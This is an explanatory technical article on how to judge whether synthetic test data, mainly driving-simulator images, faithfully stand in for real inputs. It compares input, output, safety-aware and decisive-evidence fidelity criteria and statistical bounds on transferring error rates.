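# Fidelity criteria for synthetic test data: matching inputs, outputs or the evidence a system decides on

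## What a synthetic test is meant to show

Synthetic test data are inputs made to test a machine learning system rather than collected from the world. They may be images from a driving simulator, street scenes from a generative model, or conversations with a simulated customer. A tester runs a trained system on them, records what it does, and treats the result as evidence about real use. If a car brakes for a simulated child, for example, the tester infers that it would brake for a real one. Whether this inference holds depends on how closely the synthetic input resembles the real one, and in what respect. Engineers call this resemblance fidelity, and they disagree about which kind a test needs. Much of the literature comes from automated driving, where a wrong inference can lead to deaths.

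### Why real tests are not enough

The most important failures on the road are rare, so counting them takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. Road traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Let R be the probability that a car with that fatality rate drives one mile without a death. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is Rⁿ, so n miles without a death support the claim that a car is at least this safe with confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for the distance gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). At 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. This is a lower bound because it assumes no fatal crashes. Estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8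 billion miles and 400 years.

Fleets have grown since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is enough for a firm comparison of injuries, and the company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The total also combines many software releases, while a developer has to judge the one about to go out. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change of software can require new evidence. Road testing also exposes other people to the failures that testers hope to find.

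In *C-DFF*, a paper on driving simulation led from the University of Warwick, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason for simulation: some situations are too rare, too risky or too expensive to reproduce on a road. In a simulator, testers can repeat them at will and run thousands in parallel. Waymo (2026) describes a generative model that produces matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) for a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an encounter with an elephant.

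Waymo also relies on simulation where it has too few real miles to draw on. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's own system. In the role of the driver who initiated the crash, the system avoided every simulated collision. In the role of the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of them. Using these percentages to forecast results on Chandler's streets requires assuming that the system would have behaved the same way in a real situation, in the respects that determine whether cars collide.

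How closely a synthetic test must match the real system depends on the question it is meant to answer. Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, judged simulators by purpose, since one that is adequate for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing what its cameras detect. In simulation theory, Zeigler and Sarjoughian's *Implications of M&S Foundations for the V&V of Large Scale Complex Simulation* (2002) defines validity relative to an "experimental frame", the conditions and observations that a study is about, and distinguishes three grades. A model has replicative validity if it agrees with the real system, within a tolerance, in every experiment the frame allows. It has predictive validity if it also forecasts behaviour not yet observed, and structural validity if it also reproduces the real system's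 changes step by step and component by component. They add that detail guarantees none of these, because a finely detailed part can still work differently from its real counterpart.

### False confidence and false alarms

Inferring how a system will behave on the road from how it behaves in a simulator can go wrong in two ways, which Lambertenghi and colleagues, who mapped 235 studies of the problem, call *false confidence* and *false alarms*. False confidence arises when the simulator is easier than reality, so that a failure which would occur on the road never occurs in the test. For example, if a simulator draws every lane marking crisp and white, a lane-keeping system that cannot detect worn paint will pass the test but drift on old roads. A false alarm is a failure in the simulator that would not occur in reality. For example, the renderer might draw shadows with edges so hard that the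 car brakes for them, and engineers might then spend weeks on a defect that belongs to the simulator.

There is some evidence that both errors occur. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite work in which failures found in simulation carried over only partially to the physical vehicle, and other work in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Some simulators also give different outcomes when a tester repeats the same scenario. This variation makes any departure from reality harder to measure, though it is not itself a departure.

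False alarms are easier to catch than false confidence, because a false alarm produces a specific failure that someone can try to reproduce on a test track. False confidence produces a pass that looks like any other, and the first sign of trouble may be a crash. Making the simulator harsher is only a partial remedy, because some of the additional failures would never happen on a real road. A correct overall failure rate isn't enough either, because the simulator can be wrong about every individual failure if it misses as many real failures as it produces false ones.

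### The parts of a synthetic test

The *system under test* is the fixed, trained system whose behaviour the test is meant to reveal. One that Safaei and colleagues use is a small neural network that takes a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels and returns a single number, the steering angle. They freeze its weights and preprocessing, so if the network gives different angles for two images, the cause must lie in the images.

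The *generator* is whatever produces the synthetic inputs. It can be a conventional simulator such as CARLA, which renders images from 3D models of streets and vehicles, or a learned model such as Waymo's. A tester typically gives it a description of a scene (a pedestrian at the kerb, dusk, a wet road) and gets back an image or a whole drive.

A *matched pair* consists of a real input and a synthetic input that represent the same situation. Much of the work on driving takes its pairs from KITTI, a public collection of recordings from a car, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated counterpart whose "clone" sequences follow the real camera's path frame by frame. Safaei and colleagues drew 2,126 pairs from the two. The pairs must be closely aligned, because if the virtual camera is slightly to one side of the real camera's position, every later comparison will include a difference unrelated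 to rendering quality.

The *simulation-to-reality gap* includes any difference between a simulated input or run and its real counterpart. Lambertenghi and colleagues compared a camera recording with a similar simulation and marked four such differences: the general look of the image, the model of the vehicle, the road markings and the depiction of other road users. They do not say how each difference affects a driving system, and some may have no effect.

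*Distribution shift* is a difference between whole collections of inputs in what they contain and how often it appears. The cities in Waymo's crash statistics have no appreciable snowfall, so a test set with snow in every tenth scene would differ from conditions there, even if each snowy image were indistinguishable from a photograph. Conversely, a test set can have exactly the right share of rain, night and heavy traffic and still consist of poor images.

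A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but not in all conditions. If the road in the training recordings always bends left at a row of poplars, a network could learn to turn left at poplars and still drive that road correctly. Synthetic images can introduce their own shortcuts. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) describes a steering network that outputs the same angle for a real and a synthetic image, but relies on the lane boundaries in the real one and on spurious artefacts in the sky in the synthetic one.

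To detect a change like that, a tester needs an *explanation method*, a procedure that estimates which parts of an input the system's output depends on. One family of methods searches for a small change to the image that shifts the output by a set amount, and marks the pixels that had to change. Marks along the lane boundaries suggest that the network steers by the lane, while marks in the clouds suggest that it relies on something else. These maps are estimates, and Safaei and colleagues describe their method as noisy and sensitive to its settings.

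### Reproducing a scene and altering it

Some synthetic tests reproduce a scene that a camera once recorded, with the same road, traffic and light. Others deliberately change a scene, for example by moving a pedestrian from the pavement into the lane or by adding fog. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), the Warwick group's first paper on the subject, makes this distinction and recommends pair-by-pair comparison mainly for reproduced scenes. An altered scene is meant to differ from the original, so the system's output may rightly differ too, as when a car slows down for added fog. For altered scenes the paper suggests looser checks, such as whether the system keeps relying on the same kind of evidence while the tester changes the scene in controlled steps.

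Waymo's generator serves both purposes. It can convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that the company's car would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this its most realistic mode because it starts from actual footage. The generator can also change the weather, the time of day and the road layout, or send the car down a different route, so engineers can test whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. A single run can switch from one purpose to the other. One of Waymo's demonstrations begins as a replay of a real encounter with a vehicle on the wrong side of the road and continues in generated images, so only the frames before the switch can be compared with real ones.

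The situations that make simulation worthwhile are mostly ones that nobody has filmed. A tester can measure a generator's fidelity by comparing each reproduced scene of an ordinary street with its recording, but has to assume that this fidelity carries over to a scene such as a tornado. Sometimes it does not carry over even to the next lane. Waymo notes that methods that rebuild a scene purely from recorded images, such as 3D Gaussian splatting, break down visibly when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the cameras never captured what the new viewpoint requires.

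### One steering angle, two reasons

Even when a synthetic image reproduces a real scene and the two are carefully paired, it is not obvious what should match. In an example from Safaei and colleagues, a steering network commands a 20-degree turn on both a real image and its synthetic counterpart. It turns because of a pedestrian ahead in the real image, but because of a road sign in the synthetic one, where it fails to detect the pedestrian that should have made it turn.

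A tester who compares the two angles will record perfect agreement. But if the next pair shows the same street without the sign, the network would still turn for the real pedestrian and might drive straight at the simulated one, which would be a false alarm. The example is more dangerous if the two images swap roles. The network then avoids the pedestrian in the simulator, but on the road it turns correctly because of a sign that the next street may not have, so the simulated pass would give false confidence.

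The tester could have required the two images to match as inputs, so that the synthetic image is close to the real one in its pixels or to a human eye. Checking this takes no knowledge of the network, and a fixed, deterministic network will treat identical images identically. The tester could instead have required matching outputs, which this pair has, at 20 degrees each. The steering angle controls the car's path, so on this view a visible flaw in the image does no harm if the network's output stays the same. Safaei and colleagues argue for also matching *decisive evidence*, the parts of the input whose change would change the output. In the example, that means comparing the pedestrian in one image with the sign in the other, which requires an explanation method as well as the network and the two images. By their definition, a synthetic image is acceptable for testing only if it is close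 enough to a real one in input, output and decisive evidence.

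## Definitions of fidelity for a matched pair of inputs

"Close enough" has no meaning until a tester chooses what to compare the synthetic input with, how to measure the distance, and how much distance to allow. Most of the formal vocabulary for these choices comes from *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024), which defines four kinds of fidelity for single inputs. Cheng and Zhao then worked with the Warwick group on a fifth, decisive-feature fidelity.

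### Four definitions

Cheng and colleagues start from a *scenario description*, a list of attributes and their values. For a rainy scene with one near car and one far car, it might read "near car: 1, far car: 1, rain: 1". The generator turns this description into a synthetic input s. The possible counterparts of s are all the real inputs that fit the same description, such as every photograph a camera could take of such a scene.

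F is the system under test, F(s) is its output for the synthetic input s, and Fₗ(s) is the activations in layer l of the network, the numbers that layer computes on the way to the output. The input s has a given kind of fidelity if at least one real input r that fits the description meets the condition for that kind in the table.

| Kind of fidelity | Condition on some real input r |
|---|---|
| Input | d(s, r) ≤ a |
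| Latent-feature | d(Fₗ(s), Fₗ(r)) ≤ b for every chosen layer l |
| Output | d(F(s), F(r)) ≤ c |
| Safety-aware | F(s) and F(r) agree on every attribute that matters for safety |

The distance d can differ from row to row. For images it may be the average difference between pixels, and for steering the difference between two angles. The tester sets the positive tolerances a, b and c and picks the layers for the latent-feature comparison. These can be any layers except the last, which gives the output.

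Input fidelity is the only one of the four definitions that doesn't depend on the system being tested, so an image that meets it counts as faithful for every system. A tester has to check the other three for each system, because one pedestrian detector may give the same output for a synthetic image and the matching photograph while another gives different outputs.

### The near car and the far car

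Safety-aware fidelity compares facts about the scene, with no tolerance, and someone has to decide beforehand which facts matter. Cheng and colleagues explain it using the rainy scene above and an automatic emergency brake that relies on a car-detecting network. They first pick the attributes that the network can perceive (the two cars), then those where a mistake would be dangerous (only the near car). Next they rewrite the network's output as a scenario description. A detected car gets the value 1, a missed car gets 0, and rain keeps its value because a car detector does not report the weather.

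Suppose the network detects neither car in the real image but detects the near car in the synthetic image. The real output is then "near car: 0, far car: 0, rain: 1" and the synthetic output is "near car: 1, far car: 0, rain: 1". The outputs disagree on the near car, the only attribute that counts. This is a small example of false confidence, because the brake would work in the test but fail on the road.

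If the network detects both cars in the real image but again misses the far one in the synthetic image, the outputs differ by one car. The pair still passes, because the near car has the value 1 in both. Cheng and colleagues intend this result. They describe a generator that cannot draw a proper outline for a pedestrian 200 metres away, a flaw that does no harm at low speed. The pair also passes if the network misses the near car in both images, as it should, because a faithful test should reproduce the system's failures.

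This definition depends on the choice of attributes. For example, a car 200 metres ahead on a motorway matters if it is standing still. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define a safety concern precisely, and that they assume a vehicle will make the same decision whenever the safety-relevant attributes are the same. Their condition also requires the attributes to be exactly equal. That suits attributes with the value 0 or 1, but if the description included the distance to the near car, estimates of 12.01 and 12.02 metres would count as a disagreement, so a tester would have to round such values first.

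### When a close image guarantees the same output

Input fidelity does not always imply output fidelity. If it did, a tester could compare the images without ever running the system on the real one. Cheng and colleagues prove that the implication holds under a condition called *local robustness*. A system is robust around s with radius ρ if every input less than ρ from s produces an output less than c from F(s). If the system meets this condition and s has input fidelity with a tolerance a no larger than ρ, then s also has output fidelity with tolerance c.

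By input fidelity, there is a real input r from the same scenario with d(s, r) ≤ a. If a < ρ, then d(s, r) < ρ, so d(F(s), F(r)) < c by robustness. So r is the real input that output fidelity requires.

The original proof has a gap at a = ρ, because robustness covers only inputs strictly closer than ρ, while input fidelity allows r to lie exactly at distance a. Suppose a system outputs 0 for every number below 1 and 5 from 1 upwards, and let s = 0, r = 1 and c = 0.5. Every input less than 1 away from s gets the output 0, so the radius ρ is 1. The real input r lies exactly at that distance and gets 5, which differs from the output for s by more than c. This cannot happen if the output varies continuously with the input, as a steering angle usually does, because the outputs stay within c of the output for s at every point before r on the line from s, and a continuous output cannot jump at r.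 The output of a detector that reports a car once its confidence crosses a threshold does jump. Requiring a to be strictly smaller than ρ makes the lemma hold for both kinds of system.

Cheng and colleagues use the lemma to interpret a saying among simulation engineers, "photo-realistic is not real". They take "photo-realistic" to mean that the synthetic image has input fidelity, and "not real" to mean that the network may still give it a different output from the matching real image. Adversarial examples are the extreme case, where someone alters an image too slightly for people to notice but the network's output changes. On this reading, a photo-realistic image is sure to work like the real one only if the difference between the two is within the robustness radius.

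If the two inputs are farther apart than the robustness radius, the outputs may still agree, but this is not guaranteed. The guarantee also requires that input fidelity and the radius be measured with the same distance. Safaei and colleagues measure input fidelity with LPIPS, a learned distance meant to follow human perception, and a radius measured in pixel differences does not carry over to it. Visual inspection cannot replace either measurement, because looking at the inputs does not reveal the network's radius.

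### Decisive evidence as a fifth criterion

The steering network that turned for a pedestrian in one image and for a road sign in the other had output fidelity at any tolerance. To rule out such cases, Safaei and colleagues added a comparison of explanations in *Quantifying Fidelity*. Write H(F, s) for the map of decisive evidence that an explanation method H returns for the system and the input. A synthetic input s has decisive-feature fidelity with respect to a real input r if

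d(H(F, s), H(F, r)) ≤ e,

where e is another tolerance. (The first paper wrote the map as H(F(s)). Taken literally, that would make it depend on the output alone, so two images with the same output could never differ in their evidence. The later papers give H the image as well.)

The acceptance rule combines this condition with input and output fidelity by requiring at least one real input from the same scenario to be within all three tolerances. Safaei and colleagues leave latent features out of the rule because they think comparing everything the network computes mixes the features that determine the output with those that do not.

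### A system with two features

A system with only two input features is enough to show what the new criterion adds. Let

F(lane, sky) = 10 × max(lane, sky),

where "lane" is the strength of the lane markings in the image and "sky" that of some pattern in the clouds. The real input is (1, 0.2) and the synthetic input is (0.2, 1). Both give an output of 10, so output fidelity is perfect.

The smallest change that lowers the output by 1 reduces the larger feature to 0.9. This takes 0.1 off lane in the real input and 0.1 off sky in the synthetic one, so the maps, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), do not overlap. The difference affects any test that alters the scene. If a tester erases the lane markings, setting lane to 0, the output falls to 2 for the real input but stays at 10 for the synthetic one. A tester using this simulator to study worn road paint would wrongly conclude that the system can handle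 it.

The example is clear because one feature is much larger than the other. If the real input is instead (1, 0.98) and the synthetic one is (0.98, 1), both outputs are again 10, and the inputs are almost the same. A common explanation method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with a tiny change in each feature. Only the larger feature affects a maximum, so the gradient is (10, 0) for the real input and (0, 10) for the synthetic one. By this method, the evidence has moved entirely from one feature to the other, as in the first example.

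Using the smallest change gives a different result. To lower the output to 9, both features have to fall to 0.9, so the maps are (0.10, 0.08) and (0.08, 0.10). Their mean squared difference is 0.0004, compared with 0.01 in the first example. Erasing the lane markings supports this smaller difference, since it leaves outputs of 9.8 and 10.

A third method is the Shapley value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) apply to machine learning models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from a baseline, such as (0, 0), adds the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages each feature's contribution. For (1, 0.2), lane gets 9 and sky gets 1, while for (1, 0.98) they get 5.1 and 4.9. Swapping the two features' values swaps these numbers, which is a large change in the first case and a very small one in the second, so the Shapley value agrees with the smallest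 change here.

Even the smallest-change method depends on the direction in which the output changes. If the features may exceed 1 and the tester looks for the smallest change that *raises* the output by 1, that change is adding 0.1 to lane from (1, 0.98), and adding 0.1 to sky from (0.98, 1). The maps then switch completely, as the gradients did. *Mechanism Parity*, the Warwick group's latest paper, therefore fixes the direction as well as the size of the change in the prediction. Safaei and colleagues push each prediction by 0.1, away from its current sign or side of the decision.

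The explanation method is thus part of the definition, and replacing it gives a different criterion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting explanations, states that many popular methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. Safaei and colleagues chose the smallest-change approach because it resembles an intervention on the image and, in their view, avoids some of the instability of other methods. They allow any reliable method in its place. They later compared two methods and found close agreement for one driving system but very little for two others.

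Testers must also choose how to measure the distance between the maps. Safaei and colleagues average the squared differences without first scaling the maps to the same total, so the distance depends on both where the evidence is and how large the change is. Suppose a system needs a change of (0.1, 0) for the real input and (0.3, 0) for the synthetic one. The evidence is in the same place, but the distance is 0.02, twice that between (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), where the evidence is in different places. A tester who cares only about place can divide each map by its total first. This reduces the distance in the example to zero, but it also hides that the system needs three times as large a change for the synthetic input as for the real one.

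### Which criteria imply which

Two identical inputs satisfy all five criteria if the system is deterministic and the explanation method uses the same random settings for both. No generator reproduces a photograph exactly, however, so the dispute is about approximate matches, for which almost none of the criteria implies another. Each row of the table gives a pair that meets one criterion and fails another, assuming the scenario has no other real input.

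| Meets | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Output | A brake switches on when brightness passes 0.5, and the inputs are 0.499 and 0.501. |
| Latent-feature | Output | One activation differs by 0.01, and the last layer multiplies it by 1,000. |
| Output | Safety-aware | Confidence in the near car is 0.51 for one image and 0.49 for the other, and a car counts as detected above 0.50. |
| Safety-aware | Output | The system misses the far car in only one of the images. |
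| Output | Decisive-feature | F = 10 × max(lane, sky), at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). |
| Decisive-feature | Output | F = 10 × lane, with lane at 1 and at 0.2. In both, the smallest change that lowers the output by 1 takes 0.1 off lane. |
| Input | Decisive-feature | F = 10 × max(lane, sky), at (1, 0.98) and (0.98, 1), with gradients as the explanation. |
| Decisive-feature | Input | The images differ greatly in a background colour that the system ignores. |

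Some of these gaps disappear if the match is exact. If all the activations in a layer are identical and the later layers use nothing else, the outputs must also be identical, and therefore agree on the safety-relevant attributes. But outputs can be identical when the evidence differs, as in the fifth row, or differ when the evidence is identical, as in the sixth, so the acceptance rule has to require a match on both. Safaei and colleagues leave to future work the conditions under which decisive-feature fidelity would guarantee output or safety-aware fidelity.

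Output fidelity without input fidelity is easy to produce in real image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that can also run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined the scores for 1,000 classes from one photograph with all the remaining values from another, and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19, a standard network of the time, with an error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A search on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, produced similar pictures with approximately matching scores. Jacobsen and colleagues constructed these images on purpose, and a driving simulator is unlikely to produce one by accident. Still, the images show that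 matching even a thousand output numbers barely constrains what an image contains.

Latent features are a stricter test than outputs in one respect, because they include much of what the network has computed and not only its conclusion. However, averaging over many irrelevant features can hide a difference in the few that matter. Suppose the two-feature system has 998 further features that it ignores, the real and synthetic inputs agree on all of them, and lane and sky are swapped as before. The mean squared difference between the inputs is then 2 × 0.64 / 1,000 = 0.00128. If a layer passes the thousand values on unchanged, its activations differ by the same amount. With a tolerance of 0.01, the pair meets the input, latent-feature and output criteria, although the system has switched from relying on the lane to relying on the sky.

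Comparing the decisive evidence can catch this, but only if the tolerance suits the scale of the maps. The maps now have a thousand entries too, nearly all zero, and their mean squared difference is only 0.00002. A tester who also used a tolerance of 0.01 for the maps would accept the pair, even though the difference, relative to the maps themselves, is as large as it can be for two maps of this size.

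### Which real input?

The four definitions of Cheng and colleagues require a match with *some* real input from the scenario, so they are easier to satisfy when the scenario description is broad. If the scenario is described only as a car ahead in the rain, the real inputs include photographs of any wet street with a car on it, taken by day or night, through a clean or dirty lens. The network may well give the same output for one of these photographs as for a poor synthetic image, perhaps because a smear on the lens made it miss the car. The poor image would then meet the definition of output fidelity. Likewise, the synthetic image in the near-car example does not match one photograph, but it would pass if the network detected the near car in another photograph of the scenario.

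A more detailed description leaves fewer photographs to choose from. Cheng and colleagues stress that much depends on a well-designed language for describing scenarios. But no description lists everything that might affect a network, because the tester does not know in advance what the network responds to.

The clause causes another problem in the acceptance rule. Safaei and colleagues require one real input that meets all the conditions, but for two of the conditions they refer back to the earlier definitions, each of which contains its own "some real input". Read literally, the rule would accept a synthetic image that resembles one photograph in its pixels, a second in its output and a third in its evidence, although it is clearly meant to require a single photograph. *Mechanism Parity* avoids the problem by defining decisive-feature fidelity as a distance between the two members of a given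 pair, but errors in the pairing then count as differences in evidence.

The full set of real inputs is infinite, so nobody can examine it either, and a tester has to search the photographs that someone has collected. Cheng and colleagues point out that this errs on the side of caution, because the distance to the closest photograph in a collection is at least as large as the distance to the closest of all possible photographs. A synthetic input that passes against the collection would therefore also pass against the full set, but one that fails may do so only because nobody took the right photograph. For a scenario that no camera has recorded, the collection is empty and no synthetic input can pass.

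This caution depends on the definition being lenient, though. If the definition required a match with *every* real input from the scenario, checking only the collected photographs would instead be too optimistic, because a photograph that nobody took might not match.

### The missing direction

Cheng and colleagues say they made their definitions one-sided for simplicity. Each synthetic input must have a real counterpart, but a real input need not have a synthetic one. Suppose a network misses the near car whenever the sun is low, the scenario description does not mention the sun, and the generator produces only overcast skies. Every synthetic image may have an excellent match among the overcast photographs, and so meet all five criteria, but the tests will never reveal the failure.

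Cheng and colleagues want, among other aims, a lack of safety problems in synthetic tests to give a strong guarantee about the real world. This requires the model's possible outputs to include the real system's, a property control engineers call *conformance*. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls a model conformant if, at every time step of every test case, the outputs it can produce include all those the real system can produce. If the model can never reach a dangerous output, the real system can't either. The paper cites a proof that conformance is necessary and sufficient for such safety properties to transfer from the model to the real system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) describes a stricter version that compares whole sequences of outputs, so that statements about the order of events also transfer.

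The overcast generator fails this requirement because a missed near car is possible on the road but never occurs in the simulator. A generator that sometimes draws cars as grey smears might meet it, since its outputs include both misses and detections, but it would produce many false alarms. A tester can check conformance only on the measurements at hand and cannot prove it for a physical system in general.

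A probability can express the same concern where proof isn't feasible. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that control smart-home devices, defines *false clearance risk* as the probability that a scenario fails in reality, given that it passed in simulation. It distinguishes this from *verdict fidelity*, the probability that simulation and reality give the same verdict. Suppose that 90 of 100 scenarios pass in both. If the other 10 pass only in simulation, verdict fidelity is 90% and false clearance risk is 10%. If they pass only in reality, verdict fidelity is still 90%, but false clearance risk is zero.

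In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), which Cheng also co-wrote, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue that for road vehicles, false alarms may be tolerable, but hazards that the simulation misses are catastrophic. The one-sided definitions therefore don't check for missed hazards, the more serious error.

Fixed pairs reduce the problem for recorded scenes. If the network misses the near car in a real photograph but detects it in that photograph's synthetic counterpart, the tester counts a disagreement, whatever the network does on other photographs. Cheng and colleagues use fixed pairs in their experiments and count disagreements in both directions, so their practice is stricter than their definitions. Testers would still miss the low sun if none of the recorded scenes contained it.

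### Choosing the tolerances

Every criterion except safety-aware fidelity depends on a tolerance that the tester picks, and any image passes if the tolerance is large enough. In the two-feature example, with a tolerance of 0.001 on the smallest-change maps, the pair whose evidence has moved fails and the near-tie passes, while with a tolerance of 0.02 both pass.

Safaei and colleagues suggest taking tolerances from industry standards or from distances between matched pairs of real images. Two photographs of the same scene differ a little, so a synthetic image that differs from its real counterpart by no more than that is as close as one could reasonably ask. In their own experiments, however, they set the evidence tolerance at the 90th or 95th percentile of the distances between real and *synthetic* images in a calibration set, so 90% or 95% of those images pass, however poor the generator.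 The pass rate on new images shows whether they are about as close to their real counterparts as the calibration images were, but it is little evidence that either set is close enough. Safaei and colleagues say in *C-DFF* that similar thresholds describe one particular division of the data and are not safety guarantees.

Evidence tolerances are also hard to interpret. At the 90th percentile, the tolerance in *Quantifying Fidelity* is 0.064 for the steering network and 0.570 for a network that marks the drivable part of the road. Neither figure shows how far the evidence can shift before the system behaves differently in the next scene. Output tolerances at least have units, so an engineer can judge whether a difference is harmless in a car park but dangerous on a motorway. The same paper's similarity cutoff of 0.7 for outputs allows a steering difference of about 4 degrees, because its steering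 score is exp(−5 × the difference in radians).

Safaei and colleagues did consider consequences when setting a related limit, on how much output agreement a generator could lose while they tuned it for better evidence. They worsened the outputs step by step, noted the smallest drop in agreement that visibly harmed a simple lane-keeping check, and set the limit below it, at 0.005 on the similarity score for steering and 0.010 for the other two systems. A similar procedure for the evidence tolerance would have to alter scenes, as erasing the lane markings did in the two-feature example, and measure how much a pair's evidence can differ before its outputs diverge.

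## What theory says about matching whole distributions

Testers usually report a score for a whole test set, such as the share of images in which an emergency braking system fails to detect the car ahead. For synthetic and real data to give the same score, the same inputs only need to occur equally often in both, with the same correct answers, so individual synthetic images don't need real counterparts.

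### When the average score carries over

Let x be an input, y its correct answer, and L(F(x), y) the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the system F does on that input. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Let S(x, y) be the probability that a random synthetic test case consists of input x with answer y, and R(x, y) the corresponding probability in real use. Statisticians call S and R *joint distributions* because they describe inputs and answers together. The expected score on synthetic data is

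Σ S(x, y) L(F(x), y),

summed over all inputs and answers. The expected real score is the same sum with R in place of S. The system and the loss are fixed, so if S equals R, the two scores are equal too. This holds for every system and every loss, and the tester doesn't need to know how the system works. It also deals with the low sun that one-sided definitions overlook, since a generator that draws only overcast skies cannot have the same distribution as a real road.

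No generator matches reality exactly, so a tester needs to know how far apart the scores can be when S and R differ. The difference between the scores is

Σ [S(x, y) − R(x, y)] L(F(x), y).

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the loss is 1 wherever S is greater than R and 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the sum of the positive differences between S and R, known as the *total variation distance*. The same argument works with S and R swapped, so the two scores never differ by more than this distance.

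Suppose 10% of the synthetic images and 20% of the real ones show fog, and the images are otherwise alike. The total variation distance is then 0.1. A system that fails on 1% of clear images and 21% of foggy ones has an error rate of 3% in the test and 5% on the road, a gap of 2 percentage points. The gap reaches the full 10 points only if the system fails on every foggy image and no clear ones.

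The bound is rarely useful in practice for images. If every rendered image contains some trace of the renderer, even an invisible one, no rendered image is identical to any photograph. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound allows any difference between the scores. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions.

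### Identical images, different answers

Matching only the inputs does not guarantee matching error rates, because the same image can have different correct answers in the synthetic and real data. A tester might still ignore the answers because photographs are easier to collect than to label. Suppose the synthetic and real images are identical, and a lorry completely hides a car in 10% of them. The simulator stores the position of every car, so it labels these images "car". People labelling the photographs see only the lorry and write "no car". A detector that reports no car in these images and is right about all the others has an error rate of 10% on the synthetic data and zero on the real data.

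If only the frequency of the inputs differs, the tester can correct the score without making any new images. *Importance weighting* multiplies each loss by w(x) = R(x) / S(x), where R(x) and S(x) are the probabilities of the input alone. If the answers have the same probabilities given the input, then R(x, y) = w(x) S(x, y), and therefore

Σ R(x, y) L(F(x), y) = Σ S(x, y) w(x) L(F(x), y).

The hidden car violates the condition about answers. The identity also requires coverage, meaning every input that can occur in reality must have some chance of occurring in the test. Otherwise, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

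In the fog example, clear images get a weight of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, and foggy ones get 0.2 / 0.1, or 2. Clear images contributed 0.9 percentage points to the synthetic error rate and foggy ones 2.1. After weighting, they contribute 0.8 and 4.2, which add up to the real rate of 5%. If the test had contained no foggy images, no weights could have recovered this rate. Very rare fog would also have been a problem, because a few images with very large weights would have determined most of the score.

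This calculation weights weather conditions rather than individual images, so it assumes that synthetic fog is as difficult for the system as real fog. Weighting individual images would avoid that assumption, but any trace of the renderer would violate the coverage condition. Importance weighting can therefore correct for distribution shift, but not for poor rendering. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, note that roboticists typically apply importance weighting to two sets of real tests, and use the simulator mainly to decide which real tests to run.

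### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

Ben-David and colleagues studied how well a classifier trained in one setting, the source, does in another, the target. Their bounds also apply to a system that is already trained, with synthetic data as the source and real data as the target. The simplest bound on the real error rate is the synthetic error rate plus a penalty for the difference between the inputs and another for the difference between the correct answers. In Tian's (2024) version, from the slides for *Lecture 2*, the input penalty is the total variation distance. Ben-David and colleagues count this distance twice, which is more than necessary. For the hidden cars, the input penalty is zero and the answer penalty is 0.1.

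Their main result replaces total variation with a distance that depends on the kind of classifier. Let H be a class of yes-or-no classifiers that contains F, such as all networks with the same architecture. Then

real error ≤ synthetic error + D/2 + λ.

Each pair of classifiers in H has a rate of disagreement on synthetic inputs and a rate on real ones. D is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of synthetic and real error that any single classifier in H achieves.

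The proof compares F with h, the classifier that achieves λ. F's error on real inputs is at most h's error on them plus the rate at which F and h disagree on them. By the definition of D, this disagreement rate is at most D/2 higher than the rate on synthetic inputs. F and h can disagree on a synthetic input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their synthetic errors. F's real error is therefore at most its synthetic error plus D/2 plus λ, where λ is the sum of h's real and synthetic errors.

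A tester can measure the synthetic error directly. D requires only unlabelled images, and Ben-David and colleagues link distances of this kind to how well a classifier can tell the two sets of inputs apart. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so in practice they approximate it. Estimating D from m images of each kind also adds a margin of

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m],

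where 1 − δ is the confidence level and v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With v = 1,000, 100,000 images of each kind and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound then gives no information, and the networks that steer cars generally have a much higher VC dimension.

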